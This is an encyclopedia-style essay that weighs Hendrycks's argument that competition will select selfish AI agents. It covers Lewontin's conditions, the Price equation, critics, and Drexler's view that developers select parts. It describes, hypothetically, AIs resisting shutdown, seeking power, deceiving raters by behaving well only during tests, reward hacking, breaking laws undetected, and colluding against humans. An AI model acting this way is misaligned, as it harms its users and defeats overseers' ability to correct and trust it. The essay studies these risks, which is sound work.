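# Would AI Systems Evolve by Natural Selection? Competition Among AI Agents and the Directed Evolution of Their Parts

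## What does a population need for selection to act on it?

Natural selection is the process by which a trait becomes more common in a population because the individuals that have it leave more offspring. Charles Darwin proposed it in 1859 to explain how living things change, and four years later the English novelist Samuel Butler applied it to machines. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will cause natural selection among artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and that the systems that succeed will tend to be selfish and seek dominance. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that people decide which systems to copy, so AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, and breeders have produced many meek dogs. Another objection is that selection in AI development acts mainly on parts, such as a training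 method or a piece of software, and seldom on whole agents. Hendrycks and his two critics agree that AI systems competing and copying themselves without human supervision would be dangerous, but they disagree about how closely AI development resembles that situation, and therefore about which traits it will produce.

### Lewontin's conditions

Both sides start from the same definition. The geneticist Richard Lewontin wanted to know how far Darwin's reasoning applied beyond plants and animals, and in *The Units of Selection* (1970) he reduced it to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance). While all three of Lewontin's conditions hold, the population will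 evolve. Fitness here means only the number of copies or successors that a variant leaves. A mediocre chatbot from which developers build ten later versions has higher fitness than an excellent one that they abandon.

The principles do not require DNA or life. Lewontin pointed out that they require a correlation between parent and offspring but do not specify what produces it, so cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. They also do not specify why some variants do better. Selection can occur even without scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, the faster strain's share of the population rises although neither takes anything from the other.

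Lewontin's clearest example uses molecules rather than organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a single molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of RNA's building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. When the mixture also contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one within 45 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other. The first complex molecules on the young Earth, on the account Lewontin followed, formed by ordinary chemical reactions and did not serve as templates for more of their kind. They varied, and some surely lasted longer than others, but natural selection could not act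 on them because they did not reproduce and so could not pass on their differences.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observed that the 1970 wording requires fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring, which is more than evolution needs. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Lewontin's later version requires only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait.

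Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, also argued that the conditions are less strict than people tend to assume. Selection can act on variants that somebody designed as well as on random ones, although it then explains less of the result. Copying can be imprecise, as long as offspring are more like their parents than like a randomly chosen member of the parents' generation. However, any comparison of reproductive success has to include the speed of reproduction as well as the number of offspring. If one type splits in two every day and another every second day, each individual leaves exactly two offspring, but after ten days one ancestor of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and one ancestor of the slow type has 32.

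A set of competing chatbots easily meets these conditions, because versions differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and some versions have more successors than others. Boudry and Friederich concede this and add that many ordinary consumer products meet the conditions too, so the conditions are a weak basis for a forecast. A population that meets them will change in some trait, but predicting which one requires knowing why some variants leave more successors.

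### Natural, artificial and blind selection

Selection pressure is anything that makes some variants leave more successors than others because of their traits, such as drought, disease, or a person's preferences. Darwin (1859) began *The Origin of Species* with selection by breeders. He thought that readers who saw how breeders had changed pigeons and cattle would find it easier to believe what selection could do in nature.

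In *Selection by Man*, a chapter in his later work on domestic animals and plants, Darwin distinguished two kinds of selection by breeders. In methodical selection, a breeder sets out to change a breed to match a predetermined standard. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and get rid of the others, with no thought of altering the breed. For example, owners of pointers, a type of hunting dog, wanted good dogs and bred from their best. Over a century or so, they changed the English pointer until it no longer resembled the Spanish dogs it came from, and Darwin believed that none of them had meant to. He also described two flocks of Leicester sheep, both bred pure from the same stock for more than fifty years. The flocks had come to look like separate varieties, though nobody suspected either owner of bringing in outside blood. The boundary between the two kinds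 of selection is gradual, because somebody who keeps a fine animal usually hopes for fine offspring.

In unconscious selection, people make each choice deliberately, but nobody chooses the outcome. This matters for the AI debate because it shows that having intelligent people make each decision does not guarantee that anyone controls the overall direction.

Human selection of either kind does change whose purposes the traits serve. Darwin wrote that domestic breeds are adapted "to man's use or fancy" and not to their own good. Among his examples are the hens known as everlasting layers, which never want to sit on their eggs. In the wild, a hen like that would leave no chicks, but on a farm where the owner hatches her eggs under another bird, she may leave more than any other hen there. Inheritance works the same way in both places, but the trait's effect on reproduction depends on whether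 someone else sees to the hatching.

Blind selection is selection in which no agent picks the criteria, as when cold kills the thinly furred animals in a wild population. Much of the disagreement about AI arises because people use "natural selection" sometimes for blind selection alone and sometimes for everything that meets Lewontin's conditions, including breeding. Godfrey-Smith regards the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for biological theory, partly because preference and choice also play a large role in nature, for example when peahens choose among peacocks. Boudry and Friederich accept that selection occurs in either case, but they consider the distinction crucial to predictions about selfishness. They accuse Hendrycks of establishing natural selection in the wide sense and then drawing conclusions that follow only from the blind kind.

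Natural selection and selection by humans often act at the same time. Darwin remarked that animals left to find their own food for part of the year undergo natural selection as well as any selection by their keepers. Human control over breeding can therefore account for only part of the selection pressure on a population.

### The unit of selection and the selfish gene

The unit of selection is the thing whose survival and copying selection acts on. For Darwin this was normally the individual organism. But Lewontin's principles still make sense if we replace "individual" with "gene", "cell" or "population", and most of his article examines these levels. In a tumour, for example, selection acts among cells, as the cancerous ones divide faster than their neighbours and crowd them out.

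Selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Some moulds of the genus *Aspergillus* carry a mutation called red, which lies in particles outside the cell nucleus. In a mould that contains both normal and mutant particles, the mutant ones take over, but a mould with only mutant particles dies. Selection among particles therefore makes the mutation more common while selection among moulds makes it rarer, and considering only one level would give the wrong prediction.

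A "unit" of selection can mean either of two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which are copied, from interactors, which meet the environment as a cohesive whole and so cause some replicators to be copied more than others. A rabbit is an interactor because a fox catches the whole animal, and the genes it passes to the next generation are replicators. The two can also differ in AI, since a customer deals with a complete assistant while the developer may carry forward only a prompt or a training procedure.

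Dawkins (1976), in *The Selfish Gene*, argued for the replicator view. Organisms die, and in sexual species no offspring is a copy of its parent, whereas a gene can persist through copies of itself for millions of years. Dawkins therefore described evolution as if each gene were trying to increase its own numbers. As Ågren and Patten (2022) recount in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, he meant this only as shorthand for a statement about frequencies: the genes we find around us tend to be those whose effects caused them to multiply. Some biologists still dislike the shorthand. Godfrey-Smith has called this way of thinking a trap, because people who begin to picture little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. Ågren and Patten would keep it as a source of hypotheses, provided that someone then checks them with a proper mathematical model. The same caution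 applies to AI systems, because a program can have a selfish trait, meaning behaviour that spreads its own design at the expense of others, without intending anything.

Dawkins expected selfish genes to produce selfish animals "usually", but he allowed for exceptions, the best known of which is help for relatives. If an animal carries a rare gene, each of its full siblings has an even chance of carrying it too. Suppose the gene leads the animal to die saving three siblings who would otherwise have died. One copy is lost with the animal, but an average of one and a half copies survive in the siblings, so the gene spreads by making its carriers sacrifice themselves. This gene is as selfish as any other in Dawkins's sense.

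A gene can also spread without benefiting the animal that carries it. Normally each of an animal's two copies of a gene ends up in half of its sperm or eggs. Some genes disrupt this process and get into more than half, and Lewontin listed several that spread this way even though they reduce the carrier's fertility or kill some of its offspring. In an example from dog breeding, Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cunningly manipulating people into copying them by giving the dogs floppy ears. That description is not strictly false, but it doesn't show that spaniels are dangerous. To infer that individuals are selfish because their replicators spread, one also needs a premise about what a replicator must make its carrier do to get copied.

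### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions determine whether selection occurs. They do not give its size, and they are no help when something else is pushing the trait the other way at the same time. For that there is an equation by George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, offered it as part of a mathematical treatment of selection in general, with genetics as one application. In one common form it reads:

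Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)(z′ − z)]

The symbols stand for the following:

- z is the amount of some trait in one member of the population, and z̄ is the average over all members.
- Δz̄ is the change in that average from the parents to their successors.
- w is a member's fitness, the number of successors it leaves. w̄ is the average fitness, so w/w̄ is 1 for a member that does exactly as well as the average.
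- z′ is the average amount of the trait among one member's own successors. The difference z′ − z is therefore how far successors depart from their parent.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency.
- E is the average over all the parents.

The derivation takes only a few steps, which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sets out. Let parents of type i make up a share qᵢ of the population, and let qᵢ′ be the share of the successors that descend from them, so that qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. The change in the average is the new average minus the old one, Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ and regrouping gives

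Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The first sum is the effect of some types becoming more common and others rarer, with each type's trait held at its old value. This effect is selection, and it equals the covariance. The second sum is the effect of successors differing from their parents for any reason, such as mutation in biology or deliberate redesign in AI development.

Suppose three variants of a chatbot are equally common. They flatter the user in 10%, 30% and 50% of their replies, and they leave 1, 2 and 3 successors, respectively. Developers then reduce flattery by 10 percentage points in every successor.

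| Flattery in parent (z) | Share of parents | Successors (w) | Share of successors | Flattery in successors (z′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 | 0% |
| 30% | 1/3 | 2 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 50% | 1/3 | 3 | 1/2 | 40% |

The parents' average is 30%. If every successor were like its parent, the new average would be (1 × 10 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 50)/6, or about 36.7%, so selection alone raises flattery by about 6.7 points. The developers' change subtracts 10 points, which brings the average down to about 26.7%. Flattery has fallen even though selection favored it throughout. Had the developers removed only 5 points, the average would have risen to about 31.7%. A correction of about 6.7 points, equal to the selection term, would have left the average unchanged.

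The second term gives more weight to parents with many successors. A 10-point cut to only the most flattering variant's successors lowers the overall average by 5 points, while the same cut to only the least flattering variant's successors lowers it by less than 2. Developers can also decide which variants to continue. If they gave the least flattering variant 3 successors, the middle one 2 and the most flattering 1, the covariance would change sign and selection itwould lower flattery by 6.7 points. Human control can therefore affect the first term, through the choice of what to copy, or the second, through changes to the copies.

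Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, rewrites the selection term as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best relates fitness to the trait. In the example, the variance is about 267 and relative fitness rises by 0.025 for each extra point of flattery, which again gives 6.7. If all three variants flattered equally often, the variance would be zero, and selection could not change the average however much users enjoyed flattery. Gardner also says that anyone who speaks of selection has to specify the unit (here, the chatbot variant), the population it belongs to (the set of three variants), the trait (the rate of flattery), and the measure of success (the number of successors). Many claims about "AI evolution" omit at least one of these.

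Some mathematicians and biologists think the equation is empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Frank and Gardner grant that it is an identity, true by definition of its terms, and that it predicts nothing on its own. Gardner replies that a child who has never seen football needs to be told the aim of the game, and that the equation likewise defines the aim of study by defining selection. This seems the right way to use it in the AI dispute. It cannot show that AI systems will become selfish, but it identifies the quantities that anyone who claims they will must estimate. One of these is the size of the second term, which an argument based on selection alone leaves out. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from the same two terms and then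 supposes that AI programs design their own successors, so developers no longer control the second term.

The equation also covers only a single step. Predicting the next one requires new information about which variants will then do well, because users may tire of flattery. And because covariance measures only association, the result would be the same if the flattering chatbots happened to be the fastest and users were choosing them for speed.

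### Gradient descent

A modern AI model changes mostly during training, and the usual training method, gradient descent, involves no competitors. The model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. A training program runs the model on some examples and computes a score for its error, called the loss. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the procedure with new examples, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times. In symbols, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient and η for the size of the step. At each step there is one model and one successor,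 so the covariance in Price's equation is zero and all the change is in the second term.

Gradient descent can still give a model traits that nobody wanted. If flattering answers reduce the loss, training will produce flattery without any selection among models. Selection happens outside the training run, when developers train several models and keep one, or build the next version from whichever current model sold best.

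## Why might competition favour selfish AI systems?

If the drive to dominate comes from natural selection, machines that people designed should lack it. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to rule. The two went together in our primate ancestors because clever individuals could win rank and have more offspring. But intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and doesn't supply one. Natural selection gave animals their survival instincts, but AI systems never went through it, so they will pursue whatever goals people give them. Even among animals, intelligence doesn't always come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only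 the strongest get to mate.

This argument depends on the fact that AI systems did not evolve, but selection could still act on them from now on. Because Zador and LeCun treat natural selection as the source of survival instincts, their reasoning implies that AI systems would develop such instincts if they competed, varied and left successors.

Samuel Butler had already imagined machines under selection in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in June 1863 by The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. People improve machines because they benefit from doing so, and for the same reason they may one day give machines the means to reproduce. Meanwhile, more and more people spend their lives tending machines. Butler expected humans to end up in the position of horses and dogs, treated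 kindly because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. His machines have no ambition and become dominant only because people cannot do without them. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. If Butler was right, people could lose control through selection for usefulness even if no machine ever had a selfish trait. Hendrycks foresees a similar loss of control but is much more pessimistic about what the machines will be like.

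### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, states his argument as two premises: natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, and natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. The second of these rests on several further claims, so the argument is easier to test in a longer form:

1. Many AI agents (systems that act on their own to achieve goals) will exist, and they will differ from one another.
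2. Later agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some agents will spread more than others because of their traits.
4. Competition among companies and among militaries will weaken human selection for safety.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
6. Therefore, the most influential AI agents will be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean spreading one's own design, often at others' expense, whether or not this is intended. One of his examples is a male lion that kills cubs fathered by other males. Their mother is then more ready to mate with him, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out.

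Applied to AI, the definition is broad. It covers an assistant that pleads with its owner not to turn it off or makes itself hard to remove, but it also covers a system that simply takes over a task and leaves people without work. The power loom was selfish by that standard too. Evidence that AI will displace workers is not evidence that it will deceive its owners.

### Variation, resemblance and spread

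Hendrycks doubts that a single AI will go from incompetent to highly capable before any rival exists. He expects many agents to improve gradually, as they have so far, and he expects people to want different kinds. Companies, militaries and individuals have different needs, and several models working together tend to be more accurate than one. A varied population is also less likely to fail all at once, just as a farmer who plants several varieties of seed is less likely to lose the whole field to one disease.

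That AI agents will differ from one another is the safest of the premises. But they must differ in selfishness, not just in skill or price, because selection can make agents more selfish on average only if some are already more selfish than others. Hendrycks thinks agents will differ in this way, because users will give their agents different rules and less responsible companies will give theirs weaker ones.

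For the second premise, Hendrycks uses the term "retention" instead of "inheritance". An AI's traits can carry over when somebody copies it, builds a new version from it or trains another system to imitate it. Even developers who train a model from scratch usually reuse data, training environments and an architecture (the layout of the model's mathematical function) that worked before. He concludes that retention does not require reproduction, and that any influence of one generation on the next is enough. He says the Price equation requires only similarity between one iteration and the next.

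Hendrycks cites Godfrey-Smith's *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000) for this point, but it supports only part of it. Godfrey-Smith argued there that evolution does not need replicators, meaning things that pass on their structure largely intact through many rounds of copying, but he still held that it needs reproduction. His 2007 definition of evolution by natural selection requires variation that causes different rates of reproduction, and his *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) places reproduction at the centre of Darwinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) contrasts Dawkins, who thought replicators indispensable, with accounts that require only reproduction.

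Godfrey-Smith regards culling, in which one type dies off faster than another and neither reproduces, as only part of natural selection. A company that withdraws its worst chatbots without building anything from the rest is only culling.

"Any influence" is also too weak a standard. If every developer learns from the same successful model, new models will resemble it, including those that replace its rivals. Godfrey-Smith's test of inheritance requires successors to be more like their own parents than like their parents' rivals. A chatbot made by adjusting an older one easily passes this test. A model trained from scratch by a popular method may not, in which case the method, rather than an earlier model, has left a successor.

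For the third premise, Hendrycks lists four traits that might help many kinds of AI to spread. One is being useful, and another is merely appearing useful. People who rate an AI's answers reward what they believe to be true, so a system that knows more than they do can score better by repeating their mistakes. The other two are self-preservation and seeking power. A company is more likely to get rid of an AI it can easily switch off than one that has become part of its daily operations, so the AIs that remain will tend to be the ones that are hard to remove.

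Hendrycks writes that an AI that does not preserve itself will "by definition" be less likely to propagate, but an AI can leave successors without surviving itself. Basil plants, for example, die every year and leave plenty of seed. A model that customers can easily replace may sell well for that reason, and its developer may base ten later versions on it. In an appendix, Hendrycks grants that selfishness need not involve self-preservation or power-seeking, since an agent may spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or by sacrificing itself for its relatives. Whether self-preservation and power-seeking help an AI spread depends on what determines which AIs get copied.

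Hendrycks also argues that AI could evolve very fast, because the number of generations matters more than the number of years. He imagines AIs that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, which could fit millions or billions of generations into a human lifetime. At a thousand an hour, 80 years would allow about 700 million. But that rate is possible only if AIs redesign themselves without waiting for people. If each generation takes three months of training and testing, 80 years would allow 320 generations. Short generations would speed up selection for any trait, including honesty if a developer were selecting for it.

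### Competition and human control

Hendrycks accepts that people will try to select safe AIs, but he argues that they will fail because competition will lead them to give up control a little at a time. At first, a company carefully checks the work of its advertising AI. After a year without problems, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them and just asks for a new campaign based on past successes. Eventually it may give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to those that do. Militaries face even stronger pressure. Hendrycks suggests that commanders might well accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they believed they were certain to lose the war without them.

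His main example of how this could favour selfish agents is about side-constraints, the rules that a user attaches to a goal. One company tells its AI never to break the law. Another tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, or to risk getting caught only if the fines are no larger than the profits. The second AI has all the first one's options and some extra ones. If it chooses well, it will earn at least as much and sometimes more, so other companies will want to copy it.

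The size of this advantage depends on law enforcement. Suppose an illegal scheme would bring in $1 million, with a 10% chance of detection and a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so the scheme pays. If the chance of detection rises to 30%, the expected fine is $1.5 million. An AI that calculates correctly will then reject the scheme and earn the same as its law-abiding rival, and one that miscalculates will earn less. The example also assumes that outsiders can't tell the two AIs apart. If customers and insurers can, some will refuse to deal with the less scrupulous one, and it will lose business. Hendrycks's reasoning is strongest for offences that are lucrative and hard to detect, as in his comparison with a firm that knows how to steal trade secrets without getting caught.

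Hendrycks cites the history of AI methods as evidence that competition is already eroding safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched over 200 million moves a second and followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself. It could also learn other games, but its reasons for a move were much harder to understand. Large language models then developed abilities that nobody had planned, and within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

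Developers clearly gave up transparency for performance, but competition may not have been the cause. A laboratory with no rivals might have made the same switch because the older methods could not do the job. A less transparent system is not necessarily more selfish, either. Deep Blue was safe largely because it could only play chess. Hendrycks acknowledges that companies also have economic incentives to make their models safer, but says the desire for performance outweighs them. He doesn't measure either, and only evidence from real markets could show which is stronger.

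### Would AIs be altruistic towards people?

The claim that natural selection favours selfishness needs a defence, because natural selection has also produced a lot of altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed that night, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. In biology, altruism means helping others to reproduce while reducing one's own reproduction. It is hard to sustain, because a selfish individual in a group of altruists gets help without giving any and so leaves more offspring. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms proposed to explain how altruism and cooperation survive. He argues that these mechanisms might lead AIs to help one another but would not lead them to help us.

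One individual may help another out of **reciprocity**, expecting something in return. If the helper gives up something worth c and has a chance w of receiving a favour worth b, it gains on average when wb is greater than c. The return can also come from third parties who know of the helper's good reputation. Hendrycks expects b to shrink as AIs improve. People rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them, and very capable AIs might have just as little to gain from people. Hendrycks's lecture slides, which share the paper's title, extend the point to trade.

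Economists would object that trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything, although the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. A more basic problem is that people currently give AIs much more than labour. People own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which programs run, so an AI that turned on them could lose every copy of itself. People would have nothing to offer only after losing these powers, and the argument is supposed to explain how they lose them. Hendrycks describes a feedback loop in which selfish AIs take control from people and the loss of control allows more selfishness. He says the loop begins when companies delegate decisions to keep up with their rivals, so this part of the argument depends on his claim about competition.

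Under kin selection, a gene for helping relatives can spread when rb is greater than c, where r is how closely the helper and the relative are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. An animal that dies to save three siblings meets this condition, because rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and c is 1. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round but applies it correctly. People do not carry an AI's code, so r is about zero, and helping a person would not spread the AI's design through kinship.

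He adds that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. The comparison is loose, because r measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same gene for helping, not overall similarity. Even without the comparison, kin selection gives AIs no reason to favour people. But this conclusion is limited, because kin selection also gives AIs no reason to harm people unless the two are competing for something.

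**Group selection.** Self-sacrifice can also spread if groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. Hendrycks replies that once people had nothing to add, AIs would do better in groups of their own. He also notes that competition between groups tends to make animals kind to insiders and vicious to outsiders, as in chimpanzee troops. At the moment, however, the competing groups are companies and armies that contain both people and AIs. An AI that ruins its own company is unlikely to spread, but competition between companies does not work against one that enriches its company by harming everyone else.

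Wiser AIs might be more moral, but Hendrycks argues that this would keep people safe only if three things were true: reason can discover which moral claims are correct, the correct ones are good for humans when AIs apply them, and AIs choose to act on them. He thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all three. An AI that set out to maximise total pleasure might decide that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with digital minds. An AI that followed Kant's ethics might never kill or lie to anyone, but it would not have to care whether people flourished. These are good reasons not to count on moral progress in machines, but they do not show that AIs will be selfish.

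### From "may" to "will"

Hendrycks's wording becomes more confident as he goes on. When he sets out the argument, he writes that natural selection "may" be a dominant force in AI development and that evolution "could" give the most influential agents selfish tendencies. In the conclusion, he writes that AIs "will likely be selfish". In the slides, he claims that advanced AIs "will be selfish" because natural selection "will dominate", although he still uses "may" in the supporting premise.

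If natural selection only might come to dominate AI development, we can conclude only that it might produce selfish agents. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it will dominate, and an 80% chance that it would then produce selfish agents. The chance of selfish agents by this route is then 40%, which would be an excellent reason to worry but not enough to predict that they will appear. Hendrycks estimates neither probability and offers no mathematical model for calculating them.

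Hendrycks argues that evolution is assured once Lewontin's conditions hold, so only its intensity is in question. He expects it to be intense because AIs will adapt quickly, vary widely and face strong competition. But the direction of evolution is in question too. His examples of things that evolve include car designs, musical genres and legal systems, and he says that fairer and more efficient legal systems tend to survive. He explains that many evolving things pose no threat comparable to AI because they are not agents, cannot exist without people or do not compete much with them. The danger therefore comes from AIs acting independently and competing with humans, and Lewontin's conditions do not imply that AIs will do either.

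Hendrycks also uses "selfish" in two senses. In his introduction, he says that selfish agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, but his definition covers only behaviour, not motives. Parents who love their children also spread their own genes by caring for them. Similarly, an AI that sincerely cared about its users might spread because they liked it, so the fact that an AI spreads does not by itself show that it is indifferent to people.

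### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks doesn't think a bad outcome is inevitable. He recommends using several safety measures together, because each has weaknesses that the others may cover.

One remedy is to design better objectives, the scores that reward or penalise an AI during training. Poor objectives can produce strange results. In a boat-racing game, researchers rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set itself on fire and never finished the race, but it outscored the AIs that did. Hendrycks also worries about AIs that pursue a single moral theory to an extreme. He suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates a debate among delegates for different theories. If people thought utilitarianism had a 40% chance of being right, it would get 40% of the delegates.

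Another weakness of objectives is that they can reward only what testers can see. Volkswagen programmed cars to pollute less during official tests than on the road. If a few AIs in a large population can likewise behave well only during tests, people will remove them less often than the others, and these deceptive AIs will become more common.

Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the AI. Researchers could examine a system's internal workings for signs of deception, or add an artificial conscience, a separate module that assesses each possible action and blocks immoral ones. He warns that an honesty check would miss an AI that had deceived itself. If it believed a dangerous plan was safe, it would say so and pass the check.

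The last group of remedies consists of institutions. AIs with different goals could band together to stop any one of them from seizing power, which Hendrycks calls an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. This would fail if one AI were stronger than all the rest combined, or if the AIs colluded against humans. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as they regulate aviation, where deaths on commercial flights in the United States fell by 95% over 20 years. Hendrycks would also withhold legal rights from AIs for several decades, because such rights would limit people's ability to remove harmful AIs.

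Finally, Hendrycks recommends that companies and nations cooperate so that competition doesn't force anyone to choose between safety and survival.

### Natural and artificial selection

Hendrycks concludes in his appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is not productive, even though people choose which AIs to build, buy and copy. In practice, companies choose whatever keeps them competitive, even if they would prefer something safer. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development is already proceeding by natural selection. Choices also become harder to reverse once people depend on a system. Hendrycks compares the problem to shutting down the internet to design a more secure one.

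He cites Godfrey-Smith in support, but Godfrey-Smith called the distinction unimportant only to theory "within biology itself". It may still help to predict which traits will spread, as Boudry and Friederich think it does. They do not object to evolutionary reasoning itself, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees that the debate about AI risk needs more of it.

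Competition puts pressure on breeders too. A farmer whose hens lay few eggs may go out of business, but this pressure produces hens that lay more eggs without making them dangerous to farmers. Hendrycks's best answer is that a farmer can count eggs and watch how the hens behave, whereas people may see only an AI's results. If they cannot tell how it achieved them, they may choose to copy some AIs that succeeded by deceiving them.

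## Does selection in AI development act on parts or on whole agents?

People may be selecting parts of AI systems rather than whole agents, even when they do not know how the systems work. Chemists who evolve proteins in the laboratory often copy a single gene from a cell and discard the rest. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that AI developers also mostly select parts, such as a model's design or its training data, and that AI systems therefore do not acquire an animal's drive to survive. If he is right, Hendrycks's argument is about a kind of selection that AI agents seldom undergo.

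### How chemists evolve a protein

In directed evolution, people choose what to vary, how to test it and what to copy. The chemist Arnold (2018), in *Innovation by Evolution*, her Nobel lecture, described an early example. In the late 1980s her group began working on subtilisin E, an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that breaks down other proteins. They wanted it to work in dimethylformamide, a solvent in which it loses most of its activity. Each round had four steps:

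1. Copy the enzyme's gene inaccurately, so that the copies contain random mutations.
2. Put the copies into microbes, which use them to make slightly different enzymes.
3. Measure how active each enzyme is in the solvent.
4. Take the genes of the best enzymes and start again.

The group could test only a few thousand variants at a time, and a good mutation might only double the enzyme's activity. But such gains multiply, so eight successive doublings would raise activity 256-fold. The group eventually achieved that increase in the solvent, and the enzyme then worked as well in 60% dimethylformamide as the original did in none. They had not expected the mutations that helped and could not explain them.

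Arnold's basic rule was "You get what you screen for." She could have searched millions of variants in one experiment by letting the microbes compete to survive. She decided against it because survival did not measure what she wanted, such as whether an enzyme made the right product in unnatural conditions.

Researchers in this field often use "fitness" to mean performance rather than the number of copies. *Selection platforms for directed evolution in synthetic biology*, for example, defines it as a variant's ability to perform the function under selection. Performance and the number of copies go together here only because chemists choose to copy the genes of the best enzymes.

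The microbe only carries the enzyme's gene. A better enzyme doesn't have to give its host more descendants, because chemists can move the gene into fresh cells for the next round. Pourmir and Johannes (2012), in *Directed evolution*, found that about 86% of published studies used the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and about 9% used baker's yeast, because both grow quickly and take up new DNA easily.

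Moving the gene is especially useful when chemists do select by survival. *Directed evolution provides insight into conformational substrate sampling by SrtA* describes an experiment in which researchers made about 20 million variants of the bacterial enzyme SrtA and arranged for cells with a better variant to grow faster in the presence of an antibiotic. Over a week of growth, a cell could also have done well through mutations outside the SrtA gene that made it resistant to the antibiotic. The researchers therefore extracted only the SrtA DNA from the survivors, leaving any such mutations behind.

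Biologists call cells that pass the test without improving the target gene "cheaters". In *Using continuous directed evolution to improve enzymes for plant applications*, researchers grew cells without thiamin (vitamin B1) so that only those with a working enzyme could make the vitamin. Some cells lived off thiamin from their neighbours, and the researchers had to remove them by testing colonies separately. Another precaution is to mutate mainly the target gene. *Exploring the Evolutionary Landscape with Targeted In Vivo Hypermutations* (Vanapilli Nursimulu, Ali and Shin, 2026) describes a yeast system that mutates the chosen gene about a million times as fast as the rest of the cell's DNA, so cheating mutations have much less chance to arise.

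Selecting a module means varying one part, judging it by its own performance, and copying only that part. If chemists test one gene but copy the whole cell, they also copy whatever else helped the cell pass the test.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, an essay that he first published in 2025 and then substantially revised, contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. In the "creature frame", people expect an intelligent machine to behave like an animal, with its own goals and an urge to stay alive. In the "resource frame", they treat intelligence as a pool of abilities that they can combine and direct. His case for the second runs as follows:

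1. The way selection works determines what kinds of things persist.
2. In nature, selection acts on whole organisms, which either survive to reproduce or do not.
3. Every mental ability in animals therefore developed in the service of survival and reproduction.
4. In AI development, selection acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and data, and the standard is how well they perform tasks.
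5. None of these standards includes the survival of an individual system.
6. AI systems therefore do not develop a basic drive to survive by default, even if they are very intelligent.

The second and third steps are less simple than they look. Genes are also parts, and sexual reproduction reshuffles them each generation, yet selection among genes has produced animals that protect themselves. This happened because nearly all of an animal's genes depend on the same body to reach the next generation. If a bear eats a salmon before it spawns, none of the salmon's genes are passed on, so a gene that helps the fish avoid bears benefits along with all the others. Pacific salmon die after spawning, when their genes no longer depend on the body to be passed on.

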